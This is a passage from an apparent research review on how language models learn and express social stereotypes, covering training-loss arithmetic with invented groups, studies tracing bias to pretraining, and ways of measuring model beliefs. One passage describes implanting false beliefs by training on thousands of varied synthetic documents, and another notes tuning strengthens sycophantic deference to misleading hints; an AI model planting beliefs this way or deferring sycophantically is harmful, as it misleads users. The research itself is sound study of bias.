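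Reporting bias also affects when writers mention a group. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched for mentions of 18 diseases in a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, built to resemble the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, and checked the surrounding 100 words for terms for race or gender. Only 8 percent of the mentions had a racial term nearby. Of those terms, 46 percent referred to Black people, who make up 12 percent of the US population, and 38 percent to white people, who make up 58 percent.

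Hansen and colleagues suggest that writers assume a patient is white and mention race only when the patient isn't. They also point out that "black" is a colour word, which inflates the count, and much of the text must come from outside the United States. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but its direction is what reporting bias would produce. A model trained on this text would encounter Black patients far more often than white ones, relative to their numbers.

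### What the training loss rewards

Next-word training by itself does not push a model to correct for this, because it rewards only a good fit to the text.

Suppose 5 percent of Daxes are dishonest, and the training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "Daxes are". Of these, 200 continue with "dishonest". Let q be the probability that the model gives to "dishonest" after "Daxes are". The total surprisal of the next word in the 1,000 sentences is

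total surprisal = −200 log₂ q − 800 log₂(1 − q) + C

The first term is for the 200 sentences with "dishonest" and the second for the 800 without it. C is the further cost of predicting which other word occurs in those 800, and it doesn't depend on q. To find the lowest total, set the derivative to zero:

200/q = 800/(1 − q), so q = 0.2

| Probability given to "dishonest" | Total surprisal, leaving out C |
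|---|---|
| 0.05 (the true prevalence) | 924 bits |
| 0.20 (the share of sentences) | 722 bits |
| 0.50 | 1,000 bits |

A model that used the true prevalence would do about 200 bits worse, so training would push it away from that value. The formula depends only on the counts of sentences, not on the true prevalence.

The 0.2 is a prediction about what writers will say after "Daxes are", not a belief that a fifth of Daxes are dishonest. If 1,000 more sentences began "Daxes are" and praised Dax cooking, the best value of q would fall to 0.1, even though Daxes would be no more honest than before.

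A model can still learn the prevalence from other text. If the training text also contains surveys in which one Dax in twenty is dishonest, training rewards a model for continuing reports of such surveys correctly. The same model can then give "dishonest" a probability of 0.2 after "Daxes are" and answer "about 5 percent" when someone asks how many Daxes are dishonest. But it needs the surveys, or some other text that depends on the real number, and hardly anyone has measured the prevalence of many stereotyped traits, such as laziness.

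### "Daxes are" and "some Daxes are"

The model's predictions after "some Daxes are" depend on a different set of counts. Over the whole training text, the loss is a sum over contexts c and next words w:

loss = −Σ n(c, w) log₂ p(w | c)

Here n(c, w) is the number of times w follows c. Suppose another 100 sentences begin "some Daxes are" and 60 of them continue with "dishonest". The best-fitting probabilities are 0.2 after "Daxes are" and 0.6 after "some Daxes are", each calculated from its own counts. No term of the sum contains both probabilities, so the loss does not require them to be consistent. With other counts, the best fit could be 0.9 after "Daxes are" and 0 after "some Daxes are", although anyone who thinks Daxes are dishonest should accept that some are.

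If a model were a giant table with a separate row for every context, that would be the end of the matter. Training on one phrasing would leave the other untouched. But a real model processes all contexts with the same parameters. It turns each context into a hidden state h, the list of numbers described earlier, and gives each possible next word w a score by comparing h with a list of numbers for that word, u:

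score(w, c) = u_w · h_c

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The higher the score, the higher the word's probability. When the model trains on "Daxes are dishonest", one of the things that change is u for "dishonest", which moves toward the hidden state for "Daxes are". As a result, the score of "dishonest" after "some Daxes are" changes by

η (1 − p) (h₁ · h₂)

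where η is the size of the training step, p is the probability the model had given to "dishonest", and h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states for "Daxes are" and "some Daxes are". If the model represents the two contexts in nearly the same way, h₁ · h₂ is large, and most of what it learns from the generic carries over to the sentence with "some". If the two hidden states are unrelated, h₁ · h₂ is close to zero and almost nothing carries over.

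Training changes many other parameters as well, so this is only part of the effect. But it shows that whether a generic changes what a model predicts after "some Daxes", or about a particular Dax who has found a wallet, depends on how similarly the model represents those contexts and the generic's own context. We can't work out that similarity from the loss, so we need an experiment to find out whether hedging the training text helps. Real contexts include everything earlier in the document and hardly ever repeat exactly, so almost everything a model learns about Daxes must carry over from one context to another to have any effect.

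### Statements against examples

In an early experiment, Meinke and Evans (2023, *Tell, don't show*) tested whether general statements about a group affect a model's predictions about its members. They fine-tuned language models on about 300 short profiles of individual teachers, in which 80 percent of teachers from European countries were men and 80 percent of those from African countries were women, or the other way round. The training text also contained general statements about six countries that didn't appear in the profiles, for instance that the vast majority of teachers in Italy are women. If the country was European or African, the statement could conflict with the pattern in the profiles. Meinke and Evans then prompted the model for a profile of an Italian teacher and measured the probability it assigned to "female".

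They measured the effect of the statements as a change in log-odds:

effect = ln[p(female) / p(male)] with statements − ln[p(female) / p(male)] without them

They reversed the sign for countries whose statements pointed to men. An effect of 0.52 multiplies the odds by about 1.7. The last column below shows how each effect would change a probability of 20 percent. A model that followed the statements completely would reach about 90 percent.

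| Model | Effect of the statements | 20 percent would become |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

The statements affected every model, but the individual examples usually had a larger effect. This may be partly because the models had to produce a profile in the test, and the examples were also profiles, while the statements looked quite different. Model size made surprisingly little difference, but all of these models are old, and current models might rely on statements more.

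Meinke and Evans tested in several ways whether the models had merely learned to put "female" near "Italy". About half of the statements were denials ("there are scarcely any male teachers"), which put the wrong word near the country. When the researchers replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words such as "men" and "women", the effect on the largest GPT-3 model fell from 0.52 to 0.35. When the statements named only a country's big cities and the test named the country, the effect fell to 0.22. The effects mostly remained significant, so matching identical words can't explain them, though looser associations, such as the one between "men" and "male", could still contribute.

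When the researchers added accurate statements about the countries in the profiles, the statements about the other six countries had a stronger effect on most models. For the smallest GPT-3 model, the effect nearly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.61. Apparently the model had learned that such statements help to predict the profiles. If so, a generic in ordinary text, such as "Daxes are dishonest", should influence a model more when stories in the same text bear out its statements about other peoples.

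However, the experiment did not test generics themselves. Its training statements said how many teachers were women, with phrases like "vast majority" and "largely", and no model was trained on the generic "teachers in Italy are women" for comparison.

In the work on implanted beliefs described earlier, Slocum and colleagues produced much larger effects with much more text. They started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a claim was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. They then had a model write news articles, textbook chapters, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and mixed these 40,000 invented documents with as many ordinary web pages. Training on paraphrases of the original description worked less well, and they concluded that the variety of the documents was a main reason the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

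By that standard, a pamphlet that repeats "Daxes are dishonest" a thousand times should do less to make a model believe it than a thousand different texts that take it for granted, such as a joke about a Dax and a set of scales, a novel with a Dax moneylender, or a travel guide that advises counting your change. Stereotypes about real groups appear in all these kinds of text, but few such texts need to state the generic itself.

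The plausibility of a claim also mattered. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news about recent events. A made-up trait of an obscure people contradicts nothing the model has learned, so it should be easy to implant. New text about a group that already appears in millions of documents would have to compete with what the model learned from them. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier findings that, when claims conflict, models favour the more frequent claim or sources that look trustworthy.

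### Tracing stereotypes to the text

When a model writes a story about a stolen purse and makes the thief a Dax, it may have learned to associate Daxes with theft from generics. But "Dax" may also often occur near "thief" in sentences of every kind. The training text may contain many stories about individual Dax thieves. Daxes may steal more than their neighbours, and the text may reflect that. Or the association may have come from later tuning.

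In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive attempt to trace stereotypes to their source. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of open models that developers saved throughout training, on pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence fits a stereotype (Italy is full of lazy people) and the other reverses it (Italy is full of diligent people). The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for sentence length. A model with no preference would score 50.

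In OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, scores rose mostly in the first 7 percent of pretraining, while the model was also learning the basics of language. On one of the two sets of pairs, the score rose from 46 percent before training to 58 percent after 20,000 steps, then changed little.

To test whether co-occurrence could explain this, Yahia and colleagues searched samples of the models' own pretraining text for the words in each pair. They measured how strongly two words attract each other by their pointwise mutual information:

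PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))]

P(u, v) is how often the words occur within 40 words of each other, and P(u) P(v) is how often they would do so by chance. If "Dax" occurred with "lazy" four times as often as chance predicts, and with "diligent" exactly as often as chance predicts, the PMIs would be 2 and 0, and the difference of 2 would favour the stereotype. Yahia and colleagues compared this difference with the model's preference across all pairs, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The two were unrelated in an untrained model. In both models the team checked, they were positively correlated from step 2,000 onward, and the correlation held for most types of stereotype.

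This is good evidence that stereotypes follow the associations in pretraining text. But it doesn't separate the effect of generics from that of other sentences, because a 40-word window counts them all the same way. "Daxes are lazy", "no Dax is lazy" and "the lazy constable let the Dax go" each count as one co-occurrence of "Dax" and "lazy". A group often described as lazy in generics will probably also have many lazy characters in stories, so either could explain the correlation.

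A better test is to change the text and train again. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit from one collection moved the gender scores closer to 50 on both sets of pairs, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two sets. Scores for mixtures of two collections showed no clear trend as the share of the second rose from none to all (61.0, 61.8, 61.4, 63.5 and 61.9 percent).

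Several of these differences are about as large as chance would produce. Across ten smaller models that differed only in the random seed used for training, overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.2 points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points. Also, removing Reddit removes its generics, anecdotes, jokes and arguments all at once, so even a clear effect would not have shown which of them was responsible.

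### Real differences and exaggerated ones

A stereotyped output might simply reflect the facts. Nobody can check this for most stereotypes, but diseases have known rates. Hansen and colleagues compared how often diseases and groups co-occurred in the text with actual US prevalence and with the patients GPT-4 invented when asked for a typical case. For hypertension, Black people were somewhat overrepresented in the text and massively so in GPT-4's cases. For tuberculosis, GPT-4 overrepresented Hispanic patients although the text underrepresented them. So neither real rates nor co-occurrence in the text can fully account for what GPT-4 wrote, though OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data.

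Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of the text, or may connect a group to a disease through something else, such as poverty. That small part of the text could include generics. A textbook's remark that a disease is more common in one group counts as only one co-occurrence, but it might influence a model more than a passing mention does. Nobody has tested this on the diseases in question.

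*How far can bias go?* (2024), which traced bias through a model's entire pretraining data, also concluded that models amplify imbalances in the text. The training loss gives no reason for this, since the best fit to a share of 20 percent is a probability of 20 percent. But a model's output also depends on how the system picks words from the probabilities. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, list the usual methods. The simplest always takes the most probable word. If 60 percent of the Dax traders in the training text are cheats, and the model has learned exactly that, it will then make every Dax trader a cheat. Another method picks at random after raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, where τ is called the temperature. With τ = 0.5, the share of cheats is

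0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69

In both cases the stories exaggerate, although the model's probabilities don't. Anyone attributing an exaggerated belief to a model should therefore look at the probabilities, or at least know how the system selected the words.

### Later tuning

Yahia and colleagues also tested whether the stereotypes came from instruction tuning and other training after pretraining. Overall scores hardly changed after this training. In one test, the preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14 percent in OLMo 2 and 10 percent in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 9 percent in Llama 3.2.

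To locate the stereotypes inside the models, they first added noise to the group word ("Italy"), which disrupted the model's preference between the two sentences. Then they restored the original hidden state in one place at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. The places where it returned most were nearly the same before and after tuning. Copying hidden states from the untuned model into the tuned one also restored the preference, as did copying them the other way. In these models, which had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, tuning seems to have left the stereotypes from pretraining in the same places.

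*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning and decisions. It separated the effects of pretraining, tuning data and chance in training, and found that pretraining was the main cause. Pretraining isn't the main cause of every bias. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), before tuning, models almost never follow a misleading hint in the prompt. Tuning strengthened the internal representation of such biases three- to fivefold. The difference makes sense, because deferring to a user is part of an assistant's role, while stereotypes are already in the pretraining text.

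Tuning may still change what a model says about a group when asked directly. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared the stereotypes in models' answers to questions about African Americans with those in their responses to text in African American dialect. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the stereotypes were all positive in the direct answers and all negative in the responses to dialect. This is consistent with tuning having taught these models to answer politely without removing their negative associations. But the study compared different models, not the same model before and after tuning.

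*StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models from ten providers and found that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. For example, Jewish characters worked in finance in the stories of 12 models. The paper suggests that the models inherited such associations from shared pretraining data and similar tuning methods. Because the models have both in common, their similarities don't show which is responsible either.

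### What nobody has separated

Yahia and colleagues found that pretraining, rather than later tuning, accounts for most of the stereotypes in small models. Meinke and Evans found that individual examples had more influence than general statements. Real differences between countries cannot explain their result, because each country's teachers were mostly women in some runs and mostly men in others.

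None of these studies separated generics from other sentences that link the same group to the same trait. Researchers could do so by training two copies of a model, one on texts with generics and one on texts without, where both sets of texts mention Daxes and dishonesty equally often and in equally varied documents. Until recently, pretraining models for such a test was too expensive for most researchers, but *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) offers a cheaper way. It found that BabyLMs, small models trained on a small collection of text, acquire biases in much the same way as standard models, and that their training text has enough of the features known to cause bias for researchers to experiment on it. An effect of generics in a BabyLM might not hold for a large model, and nobody has yet looked for the effect in either.

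## How can a model's beliefs about a group be measured?

Suppose researchers trained one copy of a model on texts with generics about Daxes and another on texts without them, and wanted to find out whether the copies believed different things about Daxes. One test won't be enough, because "the model thinks Daxes are dishonest" can mean at least four things. The model may associate the word "Dax" with words for dishonesty. It may estimate that many Daxes are dishonest, which is a belief about prevalence. It may expect dishonesty from a Dax it knows nothing else about, which is projection to a new member. Or it may attribute the dishonesty to an inborn cause.

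### Four questions about Daxes

A set of four questions could tell these apart. Each needs a comparison group, so let the Daxes have invented neighbours called Feps.

- **Association:** "Write 'Dax' or 'Fep' after each of these words." Seven of the words resemble "cheat" and seven resemble "sincere", in random order.
- **Prevalence:** "Out of 100 adult Daxes, how many are dishonest?"
- **Projection:** "Mira, a Dax, finds a wallet when nobody is looking. How likely is she to keep it?"
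- **Inborn cause:** "A baby with Dax parents grows up in a Fep family and never meets another Dax. How likely is the child to become dishonest?" This is the adoption question that psychologists ask children.

The researchers would ask the last three about Feps as well, since plenty of people keep wallets. Suppose three models answer "10 percent" to every question about Feps, but give these answers about Daxes:

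| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association score (−1 to 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of Daxes who are dishonest | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that Mira keeps the wallet | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the adopted child becomes dishonest | 10% | 60% | 10% |

Model A has learned the stereotype but doesn't apply it. Model B gives unobjectionable answers to the first two questions, but it would be a bad choice for screening Dax applicants for a cashier job. Model C predicts that most Daxes are dishonest but seems to attribute this to their circumstances. A researcher who used only the word list would judge Model A to be biased and Model B to be unbiased.

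The questions researchers have used often blur these distinctions. To measure prevalence, Abassy and colleagues asked models to imagine encountering a duck X and say how likely X is to lay eggs. This wording, taken from Ryu's experiment with people, is about one duck. That hardly matters for ducks, but a model may have learned to quote a figure for a social group and still refuse to judge one member by it. Abassy and colleagues came closest to asking about an inborn cause when they asked whether a property is "characteristic" of the kind, but a model could say yes for judges and hearing cases without believing that the cause is inborn. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) sorts tests of indirect bias into word association, generated text and decisions, and none of the three is about causes.

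### Sentence pairs and trick questions

Two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure association. Like the tests by Yahia and colleagues, they consist of sentence pairs, and the score is how often the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The paired sentences differ in the trait in StereoSet ("Daxes are dishonest", "Daxes are honest") and in the group in CrowS-Pairs.

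The score ignores the size of the preference. A model scores 100 if it gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in every pair, whether that probability is 1 percent higher or a thousand times as high. A sentence can also be probable just because people often write it, so the score can't distinguish Model A from Model C.

BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, comes closer to testing projection. Some of its questions can't be answered from the story provided. For example, a model might be asked which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave that answer 98 percent of the time. But a model can pass by learning to recognize this sort of question,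 so its score doesn't show how it would answer if it had to choose one of the two people.

### Making the model choose

Bai and colleagues therefore made models choose. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys, and a faster response to "Black" paired with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones counts as a sign of bias. Models have no comparable reaction times, so the adapted test gives them a list of words and two group labels and asks them to write one label after each word. For Daxes and Feps the score would be

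score = share of "cheat" words labelled Dax + share of "sincere" words labelled Fep − 1

If the model assigns the label Dax to six of the seven "cheat" words and Fep to five of the seven "sincere" words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.57. Even-handed labelling gives 0, and a complete reversal of the stereotype gives −1.

Bai and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on eight models tuned with human feedback, using 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias for 19 of them. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "black" after all eight unpleasant words and "white" after all eight pleasant ones, a score of 1. In another, it paired "boy" with five of seven sciences and "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects, a score of 0.43.

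The racial result probably exaggerates the bias, since "black" and "white" are also colour words long used as metaphors for bad and good. The bias was smaller when the labels were names of African or Arab origin, and there was none with Asian and Hispanic names. The model also can't answer "neither". A person who had to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" and "office" would probably use the stereotype too, because the names offer no other clue. Bai and colleagues don't think a score of zero is necessarily desirable, as it could mean that a model can't recognize stereotypes.

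To see whether the associations matter, they also had models make decisions. A model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Most models tended to give Ben the management workshop. Overall, the decisions were less biased than the word associations.

The test is sensitive because it makes the model choose between two people. When GPT-4 was given only one profile, of a female student, and asked for a yes or no answer, it agreed 91 percent of the time that she should study science and every time that she should study the humanities. But a forced choice reveals little about the size of a bias, because a model that rates Ben as very slightly better suited to management may give him the workshop every time.

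*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, the 2024 preprint of this work, found that when GPT-4's association score was one point higher, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were about 2.7 times as high. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so it may have chosen a decision that matched the word list it had just written. This is one reason to ask each Dax question in a fresh conversation. Another is that a model might form a new bias during the test, since Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases as they explore.

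### When the model thinks first

A model's associations can depend on whether it reasons before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word association test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes.

| Average association score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
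| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the drop. The Claude figures are better evidence, because the researchers only switched reasoning on or off.

Apsel and Jones then tested words such as "restore" and "cause". People rate both as neutral, but "restore" tends to occur near pleasant words and "cause" near unpleasant ones. The models made these associations too, and reasoning did not reduce them, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets a model apply the values its developers taught it, which cover race and gender but not words like these.

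That would make the test much less useful for reasoning models. A model that recognizes a test of stereotypes can label the words evenly and still distrust Mira with the wallet. Apsel and Jones leave open whether the reasoning models are less biased or just score lower on this task. A small prompt may also be enough to trigger recognition. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own word pairings when prompted to reconsider them, although GPT-4 had largely missed such bias when Bai and colleagues had it check its answers.

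The gap between direct and indirect answers appears with more than one set of stereotypes. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same kind of test on seven models. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but on the test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in every language tested.

### Which quantifier fits best?

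Association tests don't reveal whether a model takes "Daxes are dishonest" to be about all Daxes or some. To find out without asking, *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* puts "all", "most", "some" or nothing in front of a generic and checks which version makes the property easiest for the model to predict. For each version q, it calculates the average surprisal of the n tokens that describe the property:

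H(q) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | q and all the text before tᵢ)

The best-fitting quantifier, which the paper calls p-acceptable, is the q with the lowest H(q). H(q) measures only the property words, such as "stripes" in "all tigers have stripes". *Quantifying Generalizations* (2024) had earlier found that models were not very sensitive to quantifiers, but measuring only the property words seems to help. Without any preceding text, the method correctly picked the bare version for 34 percent of sentences that were originally generics, compared with less than 1 percent when it used the surprisal of the whole sentence. Picking at random would be right 25 percent of the time.

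Suppose a model gives "dishonest" these probabilities:

| Beginning of the sentence | Probability of "dishonest" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Daxes are | 0.2 | 2.3 bits |
| Some Daxes are | 0.6 | 0.7 bits |
| Most Daxes are | 0.3 | 1.7 bits |
| All Daxes are | 0.1 | 3.3 bits |

The best fit is "some". But the first two probabilities are from the previous section, where they came from counts of sentences and didn't depend on how many Daxes were dishonest. The test finds the wording after which the model gives the trait the highest probability. That wording will often match the prevalence the model would estimate, but it doesn't have to.

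The researchers applied the test to ConGen, a collection of 2,873 sentences with the text that came before them. Of these, 970 are generics, such as "Swimmers have long torsos", and the rest begin with "all", "most" or "some". The sentences come from web documents and from Reddit comments posted in June and July 2024. The researchers included the Reddit comments to have text that the models hadn't trained on. They used a classifier to find candidate sentences, then labelled them by hand.

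When the test allowed only one quantifier for each generic, "all" and "most" each fitted best about 40 percent of the time and "some" about 18 percent. In a much larger collection, "some" fitted best up to 23 percent of the time. The paper concludes that roughly a fifth of natural generics are weak, meaning that they generalize about only a minority of the kind. Most weak generics aren't about anything striking, so strikingness can't be the main reason people use generics when only a minority of a kind has the property.

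The estimate is rough, though. One of the generics that "some" fitted best is "Modern day birds descend from dinosaurs", which is true of every bird. Abassy and colleagues repeated the test with six other models and got similar shares for "some", between 19 and 27 percent. In all but one of the models, the generics that "all" fitted best had the highest prevalence and those that "some" fitted best had the lowest. So the test tracks prevalence on average, but it can be badly wrong about a single sentence. It also relies on one of the three quantifiers being a good paraphrase, and Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues later argued that generics don't work that way.

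### "All craguils are murderers"

The same paper tests 504 stereotyping sentences on Mistral-7B, a small open model, before and after instruction tuning. Some are about real groups ("liberals are corrupt") and others about invented ones ("craguils are murderers", "flirels are smart"). The researchers also reworded each sentence to avoid using a noun for the group, as in "craguil people" or "people who are craguil", because psychologists have suggested that this weakens a stereotype.

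| Type of stereotype | Best-fitting quantifier in most cases | Effect of "people who are" |
|---|---|---|
| Real group, negative | All | "Some" becomes the most common |
| Invented group, negative | All | "All" remains the most common |
| Positive | Most | None singled out in the paper |

After instruction tuning, "some" fitted the negative stereotypes about real groups more often and "all" less often. For invented groups, "all" remained common in the tuned model, even when the wording included "people who are". The researchers take this as a sign that tuning may not protect new groups, and that the model reads negative stereotypes as claims about all members of a group because their content is striking.

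The comparison between positive and negative stereotypes is weak for real groups. The negative sentences attack people's character, while the positive ones, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT, are about food and traditions, such as "Spaniards love gazpacho in the summer". Unsurprisingly, "all" suits that sentence less well. The comparison is fairer for the invented groups because their positive traits include being generous and hard-working.

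Even there, the result may reflect how people write rather than what the model believes about craguils. A writer who begins a sentence with "all" and the name of a people often goes on to insult them. A model that has learned this pattern will assign a higher probability to "murderers" after "all craguils are", even though it has no information about craguils. Adding sentences in which the subject isn't a people ("all craguils are poisonous", about mushrooms) would help show whether hostility toward groups is responsible. "All" also isn't evidence of essentialism by itself, since someone could think that all Daxes lie because the courts leave them no choice.

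### Why do the ratings disagree?

When Abassy and colleagues had models rate generics, whether a property was striking made almost no difference to the ratings. This seems to conflict with the result for Mistral-7B, but several explanations would reconcile the two.

The choice of model is an unlikely explanation. Abassy and colleagues also tested an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and strikingness had no significant effect on its ratings either.

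The difference between probabilities and stated judgments is a more promising explanation. A model's rating of a sentence doesn't always match the probability it gives the sentence. Across the six small models, the models' ratings of Ryu's sentences correlated with people's ratings at 0.51 to 0.84, but the probability of the property words correlated with people's ratings at only 0.39 to 0.46. Abassy and colleagues didn't check whether striking properties affect the probabilities, so this explanation is untested.

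The subject matter also differs. Nearly all the striking sentences in the ratings were about things like mosquitoes and rip tides, while every sentence in the other experiment was about people. Apsel and Jones found that some models treat social stereotypes differently from other associations, but that difference appeared when the models reasoned, and Mistral-7B doesn't reason before it assigns probabilities.

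There may also be no conflict, because the two tests measure different things. Leslie's theory is about which generics people accept, and the quantifier test doesn't measure acceptance. A model could take "craguils are murderers" to mean that all craguils are murderers and reject the sentence for that reason. Small models often did object that a generic "implies all". In that case, strikingness would make the generic seem like a stronger claim without making it more acceptable.

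An experiment could decide between these explanations by attributing the same striking and neutral traits to animals and to invented peoples, then collecting one model's ratings and best-fitting quantifiers for each. If "all" fits the striking traits best only for peoples, the subject matter causes the difference. If "all" also fits them best for animals, but the ratings are similar for striking and neutral traits, the tests cause the difference.

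### Checking predictions against real people

Most of these tests have no correct answer to compare the model's answer with. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, provided a comparison by collecting answers from real members of the groups. They chose 12 ambiguous images (four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art) so that nobody could rely on a familiar stereotype about what men or Republicans see in them.

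Three hundred Americans gave their own impressions of some of the images, listing three objects, three concepts and a feeling for each. For each pair of groups, 300 other people predicted what members of the two groups would say. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.2 model did both tasks, giving their "own" impressions after an instruction such as "You are a Republican". A language model then guessed the group from the words alone. If the groups' words don't differ, its guesses should be right about half the time.

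| Correct guesses, with GPT-4o mini guessing | Own impressions | Predictions about the groups |
|---|---|---|
| People, Republican or Democrat | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, Republican or Democrat | 51% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2, Republican or Democrat | 64% | 79% |
| People, city or country | 51% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini, city or country | 56% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2, city or country | 73% | 95% |

Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the images. People predicted a moderate difference, and the models predicted a far greater one. The models' predictions also used different words from those that either the models or real group members had used for their own impressions. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype hallucination, and say that people instead exaggerate small real differences.

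The result is an example of high projection where the true difference is close to zero. But the instructions encouraged it by falsely telling both people and models, before they made predictions, that research had found significant differences between the two groups. A model that relies on this statement may predict a difference where there is none. Using a language model to guess the group is also a problem, because it will recognize answers that fit its own stereotypes and may miss real differences that don't. The choice of guesser affects the results. When Llama guessed the group, accuracy on GPT-4o mini's political predictions was 84 percent instead of 90.

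Zhao and colleagues also say the stereotypes persisted when the model had data on individual participants. In this test, GPT-4o mini received a participant's answers to three images and had to predict their answer to a fourth. The predictions were too similar to one another, but they were almost as similar between groups as within them. This shows that the model underestimates how much people vary, but it doesn't show that the model stereotypes the groups. Both models are small and now old, and the team didn't test larger ones.

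### Refusals, wording and real statistics

A model that refuses to answer is hard to score. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, models never refused to label words but refused 20 percent of the decisions, most often those about guilt and weapons. If a model refuses 20 of 100 decisions about Daxes and decides against the Dax in 48 of the other 80, it has decided against the Dax in 60 percent of its answers, which looks like bias. Had it answered all 100, the total could have been anywhere from 48 to 68 percent, a range that includes an even-handed 50. Refusals therefore need to be counted separately, especially when comparing a model before and after tuning, since tuning can increase them without changing any belief.

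Wording and chance can also make a model seem to hold a belief. To limit this, Bai and colleagues used several versions of the instructions, shuffled the words and labels, and had the model write new profiles before each decision. The number a model writes can also differ from the answer it gives the highest probability. Abassy and colleagues found that the two matched for only 58 percent of the prevalence estimates from one small model, OLMo-3-7B. When researchers have access to the probabilities, they can get a more reliable estimate by averaging the possible answers, weighted by probability.

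Finally, a test can count a difference between groups as bias whether or not the difference is real. Both of Bai's tests use equal treatment of the groups as the neutral point, and no statistic could show how many of seven science words should be assigned to boys. Estimates of prevalence can be checked against real figures, but they can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Suppose a survey finds that 12 percent of Daxes and 8 percent of Feps are dishonest. A model that estimates 60 and 40 percent has the ratio between the groups right but makes dishonesty seem five times as common in both groups as it is. A model that estimates 12 and 2 percent is right about Daxes but makes dishonesty seem six times as common among them as among Feps, when it is only 1.5 times as common. This second error would not show up if the model were asked only about Daxes.

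With an invented group, researchers can set the true figure. They could tell a model that an audit of 40 randomly chosen Daxes caught 12 cheating, and then ask how many Daxes in 100 cheat. An answer far above 30 would be an overestimate. If the model overestimated only when the audit report also included the sentence "Daxes cheat", the generic would be the cause.

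## Do models overgeneralize when they write about groups?

A model that has read an audit in which 12 of 40 Daxes cheated could summarize it as "Daxes cheat". This summary is an overgeneralization if it makes a general claim about Daxes and that claim is broader than the audit supports. Programs that search text for generalizations check only the wording, so they can identify a general claim but can't determine whether it is too broad. That requires the source the model worked from, or a reliable figure for the group.

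### Finding generalizations in text

Searching for sentences that contain both "French" and "rude" is a poor way to find generalizations about the French, because some of those sentences, such as "My French friends think I am rude," don't generalize. Davani, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *GeniL*, use this example to explain a classification with three labels. "As French they must be rude" promotes a generalization, "people think the French are very rude" only mentions one, and the sentence about the friends does neither.

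The dataset contains over 50,000 sentences from web pages in nine languages (English, Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Malay and Portuguese). Each sentence mentions both a group and a trait that are paired in an existing collection of stereotypes, and three annotators labelled each one. On average, only 5.9 percent of the sentences in a language generalized about a group, ranging from 1.9 percent in Hindi to 8.7 percent in Bengali. The average was only slightly higher, at 6.5 percent, for pairs that people in the region had recognized as stereotypes. Of the sentences that generalized, 79 percent in English and 45 percent in Arabic promoted the generalization, while the rest only mentioned it.

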